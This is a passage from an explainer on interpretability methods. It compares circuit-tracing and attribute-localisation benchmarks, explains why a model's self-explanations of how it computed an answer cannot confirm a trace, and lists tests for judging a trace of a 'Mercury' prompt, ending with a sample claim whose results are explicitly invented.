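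Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method with the Matryoshka team's released circuits. They summed 1 − CMD over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, so a perfect total would be 12. Their method scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0. These figures come from a competing team, and in the same comparison the Matryoshka circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. *Matryoshka attribution* criticises CPR for having no upper limit and for giving most of the weight to large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because any circuit becomes faithful once it includes nearly everything.

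*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, reports that changing how one ablates the rest of the model can reverse the ranking of methods.

None of the circuit tasks asks a model to complete a simple fact. The benchmark's other part comes closer, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". A method must find the part of an activation that represents one attribute of a city. The test then replaces that part with its value from another prompt and counts how often the model's answer changes, or stays the same, as it should. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers and types of test:

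| What the researchers replaced | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Directions trained to find the attribute | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| The same, with a simple nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Features from a sparse autoencoder did only slightly better than the whole vector on countries, so a feature labelled "France" may miss some of what the model uses to represent a city's country. The trained methods did better, but they receive examples of the attribute they have to find. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method may learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model. Control tasks reveal the same problem in probes.

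### Asking the model how it knew

Asking the chatbot how it arrived at "Mercury" would be much easier, but its reply would be more generated text, which need not describe the computation that produced the first answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 differed from the method Lindsey and colleagues traced. Their graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

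The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever method helped it predict the right number. The graph has the same limitations as any replacement model, but nothing in it resembled carrying the 1.

A model's explanation of its own answer can't serve as evidence for a trace. If we asked the model how it arrived at "Mercury", it might answer that it had listed the planets in order or compared their distances from the Sun. That explanation may be correct, and it may suggest a hypothesis to test. Getting the same explanation every time doesn't make it more reliable, since the model could be repeating a standard one.

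### Judging a trace of "Mercury"

Someone given a trace of the planet prompt could ask for the following tests, provided the model gives the expected answers to both prompts and to several paraphrases.

| Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Compare each main node's direct contribution with the effect of removing it | The direct contribution is much larger |
| Remove the same groups of nodes from the circuit and from the full model | The model keeps its preference for "Mercury" and the circuit loses it |
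| Run the circuit alone, with at least two kinds of ablation | Faithfulness is far from 1 in either direction, or changes greatly with the ablation |
| Remove the circuit and ask unrelated questions | The other answers suffer about as much |
| Repeat any patch of a single direction with the whole vector | Only the partial patch works |
| Add up the influence of error nodes, if the trace uses learned features | They account for most of the answer |
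| Trace the prompt again with another method | The new nodes pass the same tests but suggest a different process |
| Predict the result of a new prompt or swap before running it | The prediction fails, or the trace is too vague to make one |

A trace doesn't have to pass every test to be useful, but failures should limit what its authors claim. A careful statement might read as follows, with invented results:

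> We studied Llama 3.1 8B on "The planet nearest to the Sun is", replacing "nearest" with "farthest" for the contrast prompt. We measured the logit difference between "Mercury" and "Neptune". With all other nodes set to their values from the "farthest" prompt, a circuit of 60 nodes recovers 85% of the difference between the prompts. When we remove the circuit, 25% remains, so other nodes can produce part of the difference without it. The result holds for five of six paraphrases, and removing the circuit has little effect on four unrelated tasks. Replacing 12 of the nodes with their "farthest" values changes the answer to "Neptune", as we predicted. These nodes help the model choose Mercury over Neptune. We don't claim that they store the fact, that no other circuit would pass the same tests, or that they explain why the model names a planet.
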